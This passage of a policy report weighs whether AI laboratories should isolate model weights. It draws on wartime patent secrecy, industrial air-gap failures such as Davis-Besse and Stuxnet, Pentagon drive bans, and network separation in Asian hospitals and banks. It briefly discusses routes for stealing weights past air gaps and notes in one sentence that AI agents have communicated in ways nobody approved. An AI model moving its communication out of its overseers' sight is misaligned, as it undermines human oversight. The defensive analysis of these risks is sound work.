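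Most of the gain from a local centre went to people who never used it. When Nagaraj and Tranchero removed everyone who had published with the data, the effects on research output shrank by only 21 to 25 per cent. The remaining gain appeared among economists who cited research based on the data, or whose colleagues used it, and who picked up new questions and methods from that work. A count of hours lost inside the room would miss this effect. If AI researchers learn from their neighbours in the same way, compartments could slow down even people who never work in a secure room. However, the economists learned partly from published papers, and a laboratory's secret results are not published.

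The remedy in this case was fairly cheap. Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that a centre costs at most $185,000 a year, attribute about three-quarters of that to economics, and value an extra paper in a leading journal at about $27,000. A centre therefore pays for itself with five or six extra papers a year, which they think a group of four or five universities can readily achieve. AI researchers are far more expensive, so a laboratory that has decided to use secure rooms should find it easy to justify building enough of them close to people's desks.

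### Eleven thousand secret patents

The Census studies provide little evidence about what happens when researchers may not share their results. The best evidence comes from the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventions into secrecy. An inventor who received an order could not disclose the invention or patent it, and from 1941 faced up to two years in prison for disobeying. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the more than 11,000 orders that followed. They covered about one in 25 applications filed during the war. In computing and communications, a category that included radar, the share peaked at nearly one in three or four.

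Patent applications filed in 1940 and 1941 that came under a secrecy order took about two and a half years longer to become patents than others in the same field and year, which doubled the usual time. Applications filed in 1945 had no added delay, because the government cancelled almost all the orders that November.

Before then, few inventors got an early release. Any one of four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which could take two to six months. An official wrote at the time that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". Releasing an invention too early might help the enemy, but nobody important would complain if a reviewer held it for another year. Export reviewers in an AI laboratory would have the same incentive unless someone also held them responsible for delays.

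Gross then compared firms that had patents before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order during the war. Firms with many of their applications under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields than firms with few. The difference lasted until at least 1960, so the temporary orders had apparently changed what these firms worked on for 15 years after they ended. Small firms and firms without wartime research contracts accounted for most of the difference.

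We cannot tell from patent records whether these firms invented less or only patented less and kept their inventions secret. Gross leans towards the first explanation because large firms reacted less strongly, whereas they would probably have reacted more strongly if only legal strategy had changed. This is a reasonable inference from indirect evidence.

He found more tangible evidence of secrecy's effect in the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. He searched five editions for 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from other patents. This suggests that secrecy delayed the products but did not keep them off the market.

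The follow-on inventions that secrecy may have prevented are harder to count. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones is misleading because the Patent Office picked important inventions to keep secret, and these eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. Gross instead compared secret patents with one another according to how long they had stayed hidden. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a Washington think tank's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 were cited 15 per cent more than those filed in 1940, which had generally been kept secret for much longer. In the later version, Gross attributes the shortfall in citations to a missing generation of follow-on inventions.

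An AI laboratory is unlikely to lose the same 15 per cent, because wartime orders hid inventions from the whole economy. A commercial laboratory already hides many of its methods from competitors, so it would lose only what its own teams could have learned from one another. The wartime result is probably a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, especially for a laboratory with many compartments.

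The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross traced new terms from the titles of secret patents through other patents and the wider literature and found that they rarely appeared there until after the war. He found no way to get that protection without the loss, since the engineers who might have built on an invention were reading the same literature as the enemy.

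## Whether workarounds undo the protection

The wartime secrecy orders slowed inventors down but kept their inventions secret. Researchers who believe in a compliance budget doubt that isolating computers even keeps secrets, because staff will open gaps in the isolation to get their work done. Their argument combines three claims: that staff bypass isolation, that the isolation drives them to do so, and that a system with such hidden gaps is less secure than an ordinary connected one. A case can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

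Industrial plants and military networks are good places to test whether workarounds undo the protection, because their operators have tried to isolate them for decades and some of the failures are public.

### Why plants keep a line to the outside

A computer that opens valves or controls a turbine could in principle run for years without any outside connection, but few operators can repair it alone. When a controller fails, an engineer at the manufacturer can log in from another country and may find the fault within an hour, while a visit could take days. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a survey of nearly 700 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training company. In the survey, 58 per cent said their organizations would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared.

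Software updates also have to come in from outside, and production figures have to go out so that the business office can bill customers and order fuel. Increasingly, those figures go to rented computers in the cloud. The previous year's survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), found that only 17 per cent of 330 respondents used no cloud services in either their plant or their office networks. Staff also want to check on equipment from home. The SANS Institute attributes much of the exposure from remote access to changes organisations made during the pandemic.

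Production data is the easiest of these needs to meet safely. A send-only link lets readings out of the plant but carries nothing back in, so an intruder in the office network cannot use it to send commands to a turbine. An AI laboratory mainly fears that something will leave, so a send-only link would be the wrong kind. A receive-only link could bring in software without letting weights out, but it would also bring in any malicious code that the reviewers missed.

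### The worm at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 a fast-spreading computer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio and clogged the site network with traffic. Operators lost a display of important safety readings for almost five hours and the plant's process computer for just over six.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003), which oversees US reactors, described the worm's route in a notice to other operators. The owner's corporate network had a firewall that would have blocked the worm, but a consultant who supplied software had a direct line into the network behind the firewall. The worm came down that line from the consultant's infected server, then passed into the plant network, which the company had linked to its corporate network.

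Davis-Besse is therefore a poor example of a breached air gap, since the plant network didn't have one. It is also unclear whether the consultant's line was a workaround. The NRC gave no motive for it, and the people involved may have been careless rather than trying to avoid the firewall. The NRC had warned operators about such lines 11 months earlier, but the IT staff who handled the warning did not tell the engineers in charge of the plant's computers. Those engineers also did not know that Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months before the worm struck.

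The systems that were actually isolated were unharmed. NRC regulations require safety-related systems to be cut off from others or to have send-only links, and the plant's control and protection functions kept working. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, so the incident did not fully test how operators would cope without their displays. The company still concluded that it needed more separation, so it put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks and required staff to document every external connection.

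### Stuxnet and the cryptocurrency miners

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap by spreading on removable drives. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control network had no internet connection. By one outside estimate, it wrecked about 1,000 of them. Most analysts attribute the program to the United States and Israel.

Accounts differ on who carried Stuxnet into Natanz. Security analysts traced early infections to Iranian companies that worked in industrial control, which suggests that a contractor may have unknowingly brought it in on a drive. Later press reports said that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer to deliver it. Neither version involves a workaround, since the contractor may have been following the normal procedure for bringing in files and the engineer would have been working as a spy. Natanz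 lacked a safe way to import files, and its staff could not have fixed that by being more patient with the controls.

The air gap still made the attack much harder. The attackers had to write a program that could find its target and do its damage without further instructions, and they had to rely on people to carry it in. Few governments and no ordinary criminals could have done this at the time. But the SL5 draft is meant to stop such governments, so the difficulty of the attack is little reassurance.

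Stuxnet is only a partial precedent for the theft of an AI model, because its makers did not need to get anything large out of Natanz. A thief who uses the same route into a weight enclave still has to bring out terabytes, past a bandwidth cap and perhaps a bag search. Stuxnet is a much closer precedent for sabotage, since someone who wants to corrupt a training run does not have to bring out that data.

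In July 2019 Ukraine's security service searched the South Ukraine nuclear power plant and seized cryptocurrency mining equipment, which earns money by running calculations that use a lot of electricity. Staff had allegedly connected it to the internet from administrative offices. Investigators treated the case as a possible leak of state secrets about the plant's physical protection, though the equipment was reportedly not connected to the industrial network.

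The miners broke the plant's isolation for private gain, so this was misuse. A faster import desk or a better software library would not have deterred them. Monitoring the power supply and searching regularly for unknown devices might have stopped them. An AI laboratory would tempt such people even more, since it owns some of the world's most valuable computing hardware.

### Surveys that count something else

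No recent public survey appears to measure how many unapproved connections industrial plants have. Many operators could not say how many they have, because they would struggle to recognise an unapproved connection without a list of approved ones. Christopher found that about 31 per cent of respondents had either no formal central list of the remote access points in their control systems or no list at all.

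The closest figure to a count of workarounds is that half of the incidents in Christopher's survey involved unauthorised access from outside. Some of those incidents may have involved no workaround, because an intruder can use a stolen password to get in through an approved connection. The 2026 survey offers some support for this. According to Muncaster, its joint most common types of incident, at 31 per cent each, were ransomware and the compromise of logins that worked on both the office and the plant networks.

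Approved remote access is itself weakly guarded. No more than 13 per cent of Christopher's respondents had fully introduced session recording, live approval of each session, or controls that recognise industrial devices. The most common obstacle, named by 60 per cent, was a lack of staff, time or money, followed by old equipment that could not support the controls. Many of these operators lacked the resources to supervise the connections they had chosen to keep, so they may not be cases of strict isolation being tried and failing.

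The share of responding organisations that reported an incident rose from 22 per cent in 2025 to 34 per cent in 2026. Among those that had an incident, the share reporting stolen intellectual property rose from 6 to 31 per cent. That fivefold increase is hard to explain by attackers' behaviour alone. The number of respondents roughly doubled between the two surveys, so some of the change may come from a different mix of organisations. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that detection slowed and that security chiefs were more confident than their engineers that the plants would withstand an attack.

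Companies that sell security products publish more dramatic numbers:

- Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack* (2026) gives the result of a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders, 58 per cent of whom reported an attack that affected operations in the past year. That is well above the 34 per cent in the SANS survey, which counted any incident, harmful or not.
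- Kovacs (2026), in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, reports an analysis by Forescout. OT, or operational technology, is the trade's name for industrial control and similar systems. They often share a stretch of network with ordinary office equipment.

Both companies benefit when customers feel vulnerable, and Claroty's respondents may differ considerably from those of SANS. But if Forescout's figure is even roughly right, most breaches in industry happen on networks that weren't fully isolated, so they provide little evidence about whether isolation works.

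### The Pentagon's ban on memory sticks

Military networks offer a better test, because the US Defense Department keeps its classified networks apart from the internet. In 2008 a worm got into them anyway. William Lynn, then the deputy secretary of defense, later wrote that the infection started when an infected flash drive was put into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and he blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The worm spread to classified and unclassified computers, and the clean-up took more than a year.

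In November 2008 US Strategic Command banned memory sticks and other removable storage from military networks. Until then troops had routinely used them to move maps, briefings and software between machines, especially where connections were slow. The person who plugged in the infected drive was probably doing the same. So this failure, like the one at Natanz, came through an ordinary way of moving files, which the ban then made a violation.

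In February 2010 Strategic Command partly lifted the ban, allowing drives that the government had bought and registered to be used for essential missions when no other method would do. Commanders evidently decided that some work could not continue without a way to carry data between systems. The exceptions brought back some of the risk. In 2011 the Air Force found malicious software on computers that supported its drone crews at a base in Nevada, and said that it had been on portable drives approved for such transfers. The software did not reach the flight controls, which were on a separate system.

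The rules tightened again at the end of 2010, after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents to rewritable discs. Manning wanted to publish the documents rather than finish her work, so her case was a leak and, like the mining equipment in Ukraine, not a workaround.

These events span only about three years, and nobody has published counts of infections or secret drive use before and after the ban. They suggest that a total ban is hard to maintain when people have no other way to do necessary work. The command that imposed the ban relaxed it openly, which at least let security staff register and inspect the drives. The events don't show that the troops ignored the ban.

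### Signal and the secure room

On 15 March 2025, about two hours before US aircraft began striking Houthi forces in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the launch and strike times to a 19-member group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The members included a journalist whom the National Security Advisor had added by mistake. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, concluded that Hegseth had broken the department's rules by using a personal phone for official business and an unapproved app for non-public information. Hegseth replied that the message was an unclassified summary. The inspectors accepted that he had the authority to declassify the material.

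Isolation did not force him to use Signal. He spent that day in a temporary SCIF at his residence, with an aide whose job was to connect him to other officials, and he had several secure ways to send the same details. He declined to be interviewed, so the inspectors could not ask why he chose the app. One plausible reason is that the other members were already using it. A secure channel is little use to someone whose colleagues are all talking elsewhere, and a laboratory that introduces an approved chat system for only some of its teams could have the same problem.

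The inspectors found that the message put pilots and the mission at risk, because the Houthis could have moved or prepared if they had seen it. They also found that this did not happen.

The same report describes a less famous workaround that is more clearly related to isolation. Nobody may bring a phone into the Secretary's office suite at the Pentagon. In February 2025, at Hegseth's request, communications staff left his personal phone outside and ran a cable from it to a screen, keyboard and mouse inside. He said he wanted to receive non-official messages more easily during the day. Staff considered the arrangement compliant, but they removed it by late April, before the inspectors could examine it, so nobody outside the office knows whether it was compliant. Few researchers could get a security team to build them something similar, so most would have to walk to a phone locker to check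 their messages.

The inspectors did not treat the Secretary's conduct as unique. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviews seven earlier reports on unapproved messaging, and staff turned out to have had a variety of reasons:

- When the pandemic sent people home, some used unapproved video calls and their own laptops because their part of the department was not ready for so much remote work.
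- Air Force staff in Romania, who handled shipments to Ukraine, sent official information from personal devices. Their command had not given them the equipment to do the job through approved channels.
- Commands that worked with foreign militaries found that the approved tools did not meet all their needs, and that some partners could not use them.
- At the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, 4 of the director's 11 subordinates described a perception that an unapproved app served to avoid public records law.

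The first three groups had work to do and no adequate approved tool, which nearly fits the standard definition of a workaround. The last group, if the perception was right, wanted to escape scrutiny and so would not have wanted a better tool that kept records. Other staff believed that an encrypted commercial app was secure enough.

The department's rules allow unapproved messaging when there is a critical need, official channels are unavailable or impractical, and the use serves the government. In 2023 the department set up a procedure for requesting exceptions, but the 2025 revision of the main rule left it out. The office responsible has since acknowledged the confusion and conceded that current tools do not fully meet commands' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with allies. As of September 2025, the department had not completed 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports.

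The department also does not know how common the practice is. The inspectors asked for a department-wide assessment. The Pentagon's intelligence and security office said it could not conduct one, citing its limited authority and privacy concerns, and offered to put two questions to the department's components, probably in 2027. One would ask whether leaders and supervisors know if their staff use unapproved apps. The inspectors rejected this offer as inadequate and too late. They were right to reject it, because managers who quietly approve of a workaround are unlikely to report it.

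### Judging the three claims

Strong evidence from hospitals, a large multinational and the Pentagon shows that people bypass security controls. In Singapore's hospitals, staff turned to their phones after network separation. AI agents have also communicated in ways that nobody approved. But most of the documented workarounds involve logins, messaging or home working, and hardly any involve a cleared employee secretly carrying a drive across an air gap to save time. Anyone who did this would have good reason to hide it, so the scarcity of known cases proves little about how often it happens.

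Whether isolation causes the breaches depends heavily on the case:

| Case | Did someone break a rule to get work done? | Part played by isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Unknown | None established; the networks were linked |
| US military worm, 2008 | Probably not; drives were in normal use | Created a need to carry files by hand |
| Natanz | Probably not | Made drives the way in |
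| South Ukraine plant, 2019 | No; private gain | None |
| Pandemic home working | Yes | Approved remote tools were missing |
| Air Force staff in Romania | Yes | Approved equipment was missing |
| Signal chat, 2025 | Unclear | Secure channels were available |

Both clear workarounds occurred where an organisation banned the convenient tool without supplying another. This fits the designers' view better than the view that isolation is inherently self-defeating. In Romania, the inspectors recommended that the Air Force provide proper equipment, and they have since closed that recommendation as complete. They did not report whether people then stopped using personal phones, which would have tested this explanation.

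The remaining claim, that a bypassed system is less secure than a connected one, has the weakest support. None of the cases in the table includes the failure rate of similar connected systems, which is the comparison the claim needs. Nobody publishes the number of isolated plants either, and ten breaches would be alarming among 20 plants but reassuring among 20,000. News coverage leaves out isolated networks that keep intruders out for a decade, and some failures also go unreported. An NRC official told CBS News that the regulator had heard about the Davis-Besse infection "through the grapevine", and a state that has stolen secrets from an isolated network has every reason to keep quiet. These two reporting biases work in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large either one is.

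One comparison in the SANS data supports stricter rules. Christopher reports that sites under mandatory security regulation had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. The comparison tests regulation rather than isolation, although regulated sites did restrict remote access more. It also rests on small numbers. If all 330 respondents answered, about 73 had an incident, and about six of those (8 per cent) reported a risk to safety or reliability.

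A hypothetical calculation shows roughly how many workarounds would cancel the benefit of isolation. Suppose a connected system has a 20 per cent chance of a serious intrusion each year, the same system behind a well-kept air gap has a 2 per cent chance, and each unscanned memory stick adds an independent 1 per cent chance. With n sticks a year, the isolated system's risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99ⁿ. Five sticks raise the risk from 2 to about 7 per cent, which is a serious loss of protection but still far better than being connected. The risk reaches 20 per cent at about 20 sticks, or about 200 if each stick adds only 0.1 per cent.

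An air gap could weaken security if it makes people complacent. Staff who trust it may put off security updates and stop watching for intruders inside the network, so that one infected USB stick does far more damage than it would on a well-maintained connected network. At Davis-Besse, an unpatched flaw and an open link to the corporate network let the worm spread once it was past the firewall. Complacency is the most credible way for isolation to backfire, and a laboratory can guard against it by maintaining and monitoring its isolated machines as if they were connected.

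The calculation also treats all intrusions alike. Routinely carrying drives out creates a far greater risk of weight theft than routinely carrying them in, because a pocket-sized drive can hold a two-terabyte model and avoids the bandwidth cap. If a laboratory has to tolerate people informally bringing drives in, it should make sure that none of those drives leave.

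## Whether strict separation lasts

Organisations can also give up isolation openly. US Strategic Command partly did so when it let some memory sticks back onto military networks 15 months after banning them. Singapore, South Korea and Japan each imposed network separation on a large workforce and later loosened it, or planned to, for some of the people affected. Network separation is milder than an air gap around a laboratory, because most staff can still browse on another device. A stricter regime would presumably be even harder to maintain, unless it covered fewer staff or they were more convinced that they needed it.

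### Two terminals for twenty people

In June 2016 Singapore's government announced that it would cut internet access on about 100,000 work computers used by public servants by May 2017. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the country's digital plans, said that "segregation is not the same as cutting off access", since officials could still go online elsewhere.

Rice Media spoke to some of them almost a year after the cut. A man at the tourism board shared two internet terminals with about 20 colleagues and walked over to one several times a day to download files that companies had sent him. Even officials with a second laptop had to move material between devices. One official who found a spreadsheet formula online had to email it to himself to use it at his desk. He did the same with strangers' email addresses, or typed them out by hand.

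Most of the six people quoted had got used to the arrangement. One had since left the service and another was about to leave. The one about to leave said she could not do her best work with so many hurdles, although the article does not establish that separation drove either of them out. A third worked in a department with very sensitive data, which had separated its computers years before the rest of the government did. He wanted a more convenient system but thought a leak would be worse than the inconvenience. Six anonymous interviews can't show how the whole service felt, but his department is at least one case where separation lasted and staff understood the reason for it.

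### Singapore's hospitals after the SingHealth breach

Singapore's public hospitals still had internet access on their work computers in mid-2018, when attackers copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics. The attackers had the characteristics of a state-linked group, according to *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. They evaded detection for a long time and got back into the network after staff noticed them.

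SingHealth cut its staff computers off from the internet on 20 July, and the other two public hospital groups did the same by 23 July. In *Temporary Internet Surfacing Separation Implemented At All Public Healthcare Clusters* (2018), Singapore's Ministry of Health warned patients to expect longer waits. Hospitals had been using the internet to read laboratory reports, retrieve screening results, register births and deaths, hold video consultations and process payments. Departments that could not work without the internet got shared workstations.

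That November, James Yip, the ministry's chief data adviser, told a committee of inquiry that internet separation meant staff had to look up patients' insurance details, work-permit status and medical savings on separate, shared devices (The New Paper, *Internet separation has lengthened waiting times for patients*). Patients waited longer as a result, and staff used their own phones for work, which created new security risks. Yip said staff and patients had accepted this after the attack, but that it was not sustainable and would eventually raise the price of healthcare.

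Yip gave no figures for the delays or for how many people used their phones. The phone use fits the theory that burdensome controls push staff into bypassing them, though he described it as something the hospitals' work now required rather than as secret rule-breaking.

The inquiry found no further suspicious activity after the separation, whereas earlier attempts to contain the attack had not stopped it. Separation may have helped, but nobody can tell how much, because technicians also rebuilt servers from clean copies, blocked connections to machines the attackers were thought to control, and disabled the tool that had let them in. The committee also concluded that the theft had not been inevitable, because staff could have fixed many of the technical weaknesses beforehand and some staff failed to act on clear signs of an attack.

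By January 2019 the government had a plan to replace the emergency measure. Singapore's Ministry of Health said in its *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019) that hospitals could continue with separation but needed something "more efficient and sustainable". It listed problems in emergency care, prescribing, research and teaching. Separation had interrupted the internet video service that some hospitals without their own neurologists used to consult specialists about suspected strokes, which need urgent treatment, and the authorities had to provide a dedicated line to restore it.

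The plan sorted staff by what their jobs required:

- Some administrative staff would have no internet access, because their routine work did not call for it.
- Most staff would keep a separate device for the internet, with more convenient arrangements than before.
- Clinicians who urgently had to check a drug or a toxin against a patient's record would get both on one screen, through a "virtual browser".

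A virtual browser opens web pages on a closely monitored server and sends the user only a picture of them. Malicious code in a page stays on the server unless it exploits a flaw in the server or in the link to the user. The hospitals had been testing this before the attack. After the attack, the ministry planned a pilot of about six months with selected staff, including pharmacists and emergency doctors at one hospital group, and kept internet separation in place for everyone else in the meantime.

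While the health ministry looked for ways to give clinicians easier internet access, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency was restricting connections between machines. It told operators in all critical sectors to remove non-essential links to outside networks and install one-way gateways to prevent leaks. The two policies are compatible because doctors need the internet for tasks such as looking up an antidote, which don't require the patient database to be online.

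### Eleven years of separation in South Korea's banks

South Korea introduced its network separation rule after a cyberattack paralysed several banks and broadcasters in 2013. Financial firms have had to keep their internal networks separate from the internet since that September, according to The Korea Times' *Financial firms to be allowed to use generative AI, cloud computing* (2024). They had to block internet access on office computers and physically separate the machines that staff used for operations, software development and security.

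Developers disliked network separation more than anyone else did. Kim Hyunkyung, a professor of IT policy, wrote in The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Network Separation Regulations and the Principle of Technological Neutrality* that even developers who never handled customer data struggled to access open-source code and software libraries, and that many were reluctant to join the industry. She added that foreign regulators rarely require private firms to use a particular security technology like this. They let firms choose their defences, and firms that choose badly face lawsuits and heavy damages.

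Kim also argued that mandating a single technology makes people rely on it too much. She pointed to Stuxnet and to attacks on South Korea's nuclear power company in 2014 and defence ministry in 2016, all of which happened despite separation. These cases show that separation can fail, but not how often it succeeds. In the defence ministry attack, investigators found a server connected to both the internet and the military's internal network, so part of the failure was that the networks had not been kept apart.

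The rule stayed in place for about a decade despite such complaints, with only limited exceptions. During the pandemic, for example, the regulator let general employees log in to internal systems from home. In August 2024 the Financial Services Commission, which regulates the industry, published a plan to loosen the rule in stages. *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) acknowledges complaints that separation was inefficient and an obstacle to research and development. The commission proposed letting firms use generative AI and more cloud software, with approval for each use through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that exempts particular firms from a rule under supervision. It also planned to revise the regulation itself so that firms could separate development systems less strictly.

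Firms had put up with the inefficiency since 2013. By 2024, changes in the tools had made the rule much more burdensome, although no one had tightened it. When a bank ran its software on its own servers, separation mainly blocked browsing, downloads and email attachments. As suppliers moved their products to the cloud, separation began to block the software itself, and most generative AI services had only ever been available through the cloud.

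### Approval for a model that was already old

The sandbox reduced this tool lag but did not remove it, because a firm needed new approval, which could take several months, whenever the name or version of its AI model changed. The Korea Times' *Financial sector faces hurdles in AI adoption despite eased network separation rule* (2025) describes a large firm that won approval in 2025 for a service based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The firm had just finished setting up the system when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November, more than two and a half years after GPT-4 first came out. It would have to apply again to use the new model.

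Suppose approval always takes four months and a firm applies on the day each new version comes out. If the supplier releases one version a year, the firm has the latest version for eight months out of twelve. If it releases one every six months, the firm has the latest version for two months out of six. If it releases one every three months, the firm never has the latest version. Even if reviewers work just as fast, an approval process that is tolerable for accounting software can therefore be unworkable for AI, because new versions come out more often.

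Releases soon came faster than that. Lee Hye-min, who runs the financial technology firm Pinda, told a forum at the National Assembly in June 2026 that new models were appearing every few days or weeks while firms had to apply for approval with old ones. She also said that suppliers offered only a limited selection in South Korea, whereas firms in Japan could use several of the latest models. Some of the lag therefore came from suppliers, and ending separation would not remove that part. Digital Today's *Finance industry needs lower network segregation and infrastructure barriers* reports that the head of an AI cloud company told the same forum he had not been able to supply a single financial firm in more than four years, partly because of the rule. Both speakers stood to gain from looser rules, but the dates alone make the approval delays credible.

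An AI laboratory that runs its own models inside the boundary avoids the worst of this, but it would still have the problem with everything it doesn't make itself, including any models from other companies that it wanted to compare with its own.

### From office software to cyber defence

The Financial Services Commission's first permanent exemption, proposed in January 2026, lets firms use ordinary cloud software on their internal networks without sandbox approval. *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026), from the commission, reports that 32 firms had received permission to run 85 programs under the sandbox since September 2023. The commission considered the results stable enough to justify the exemption.

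This is a sensible way to loosen a control, but 85 programs is a small sample. Even if none of them had suffered a breach, the chance of a breach per program over the trial could have been as high as about 3.5 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level), assuming the programs were independent and equally risky. A bank might accept that risk for a program that books meeting rooms, but an AI laboratory couldn't accept it for a tool with access to its weights.

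*Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026), from the Financial Services Commission, describes a similarly limited exemption. It took effect on 20 April but did not cover personal identification or credit information. The Financial Security Institute, an industry security body, had to screen each program before firms could use it. Firms had to check their own compliance every six months and control which devices could connect.

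In May the commission loosened the separation rule further, for a different reason. Its officials had met banks' security chiefs to discuss Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that could help attackers find weaknesses in software. The Asia Business Daily's *"Defending AI with AI"...Government Loosens Network Separation for Security AI* attributes the decision to fears that even complete separation could not fully block attacks aided by such models. Firms wanted to find the weaknesses before attackers did, but the rule kept them from using the strongest AI tools.

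The Financial Services Commission offered one-year exemptions from network separation rules, only for cyber defence (*Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector*, 2026). Only the 49 firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 regular staff could apply, and experts would assess their security before the commission approved them. Participants had to add other safeguards and report what they learned. According to a Korean press report, *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* (도, 2026), AI examined millions of lines of code within hours in the first trial and found flaws consistently, regardless of the skill of the staff using it. The report doesn't mention how many flaws were serious or were false alarms.

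For the second round, the commission lowered the threshold to 2 trillion won and 300 staff and admitted electronic payment firms and similar businesses. Seventy-five firms were eligible, and the commission would choose 15 of them, according to *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (Financial Services Commission, 2026). Large firms still had the advantage because the assessment rewarded experience with AI, an official conceded to 임 in *금융권 망분리 테스트 신청 문턱 낮췄지만 또 '대형사 우위'* (2026).

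Easing separation in this order makes some sense, because a firm needs little skill to rely on separation, whereas a connected firm has to notice intruders and repair flaws quickly. But small firms go without the tools for longest, and they may need the most help finding their own weaknesses.

Supporters of strict isolation usually weigh lost productivity against added security, but these banks complained that separation was harming security too. A bank could stay isolated and run an openly available model inside its own network, though that model would probably be weaker than the ones its attackers used. The banks' complaint does not by itself justify reconnecting every office computer, since a narrow exemption for scanning code may be enough to solve the problem.

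### The breaches and the plan to end the rule

South Korea's Shinhan Bank confirmed a data breach on 30 September 2026. The attackers probably used AI agents to look for weaknesses and got in through a service for loan recruiters, according to The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026). They exposed the data of about 25,000 customers. Two more of the country's largest banks reported far smaller breaches that week, affecting 119 customers at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana (Lee, *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026).

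By 3 November the authorities had received reports of 40 incidents at 37 financial companies since the Shinhan breach. These exposed more than 473,000 records, and thieves took at least 1 billion won, or roughly $737,000. Two days later the commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, announced a task force to plan how to replace separation with an AI-based security system. Park (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, reports that the plan is due by the end of March 2027 and that better-defended firms may move first.

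Judging by the dates, the breaches did not prompt this decision, though they may have hurried it. The commission had raised the possibility in May of lifting the rule completely, and in July it promised to develop plans quickly for firms with enough expertise, according to The Investor.

They also do not show that attackers had defeated separation. A service for loan recruiters presumably had to be reachable from outside the bank, and cutting off the internet at employees' desks does not protect a page like that. The rule may have kept the intruders away from more valuable systems. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security quoted by Park, credits it with stopping intrusions from spreading to critical systems. He would keep separation but vary its degree with the importance of the data, and he warned that each new outside connection gives hackers another chance.

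The government may end up close to his position. *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다* (손, 2026) reports that the task force's agenda includes protecting data according to its importance, "zero trust" (checking every request, even from inside the network) and the liability of chief executives. The commission also intends to make the exemptions for cyber defence permanent. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) reports that by 1 December the commission was describing a complete lifting of the rule as a step only for firms with advanced security, although some headlines had announced it without that limit. The 2013 separation rule still applies to everyone else, with exceptions.

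### Japan's three networks

Japan imposed separation on its local governments after attackers took about 1.25 million people's records from the national pension service in 2015. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had municipalities divide their systems into three networks. One held systems that used residents' national identification numbers, another handled internal administration over a closed government network, and the third connected to the internet. Staff could open a file from outside on the administrative network only after it had been cleaned of possible malicious code.

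The ministry credited the separation with a large fall in security incidents. But in 2020 it began to allow looser designs, because staff found the divisions inconvenient and municipalities wanted cloud services and remote work. Municipalities that accepted closer monitoring and outside checks could move their employees' computers, and in one version some administrative systems, to the internet side. In 2024 the ministry added a design that keeps the computers on the administrative network but lets them connect directly to approved cloud services. The systems with identification numbers stayed separate throughout.

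Municipalities could keep the original three networks, so a town with little security expertise could stay with strict separation and avoid the monitoring that the looser designs require.

### What the governments gave up and what they kept

| | Singapore's hospitals | South Korea's banks | Japan's local governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for separation | Theft of patient records, 2018 | Attack on banks and broadcasters, 2013 | Theft of pension records, 2015 |
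| Time until a broad plan to loosen it | Six months | Eleven years | About five years |
| Reason for loosening it | Delays to care and administration | Cloud software and generative AI, then attacks aided by AI | Inconvenience, cloud services and remote work |
| What changed | Pilot of virtual browsers for selected staff | Cloud software, approved AI services, tools for cyber defence | Staff computers could move to the internet side |
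| What stayed separate | Most staff computers | Most systems at most firms; personal data barred from the general cloud exemption | Systems using identification numbers |

All three governments acted quickly after an attack and loosened the rule later, when the work suffered. How soon each government loosened its rule probably depended partly on who bore the burden. In Singapore, patients felt the delays at once, and a doctor could explain to an inquiry why a stroke consultation should not depend on a shared terminal. A bank's developers could wait years for a software library without any customer noticing. An AI laboratory is more like the bank. Its management might underestimate the burden for a long time, because researchers would bear most of it out of public view.

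The three cases suggest that strict separation ends sooner when the tools inside lag behind those available outside, though three cases with so many differences can't establish how long it lasts in general. Japan and South Korea both loosened their rules as useful software moved to the cloud, and South Korea loosened its rules faster once AI models began to change every few months or weeks. Staff can get used to a locked door or a second laptop more easily than to a tool gap, because the gap keeps widening.

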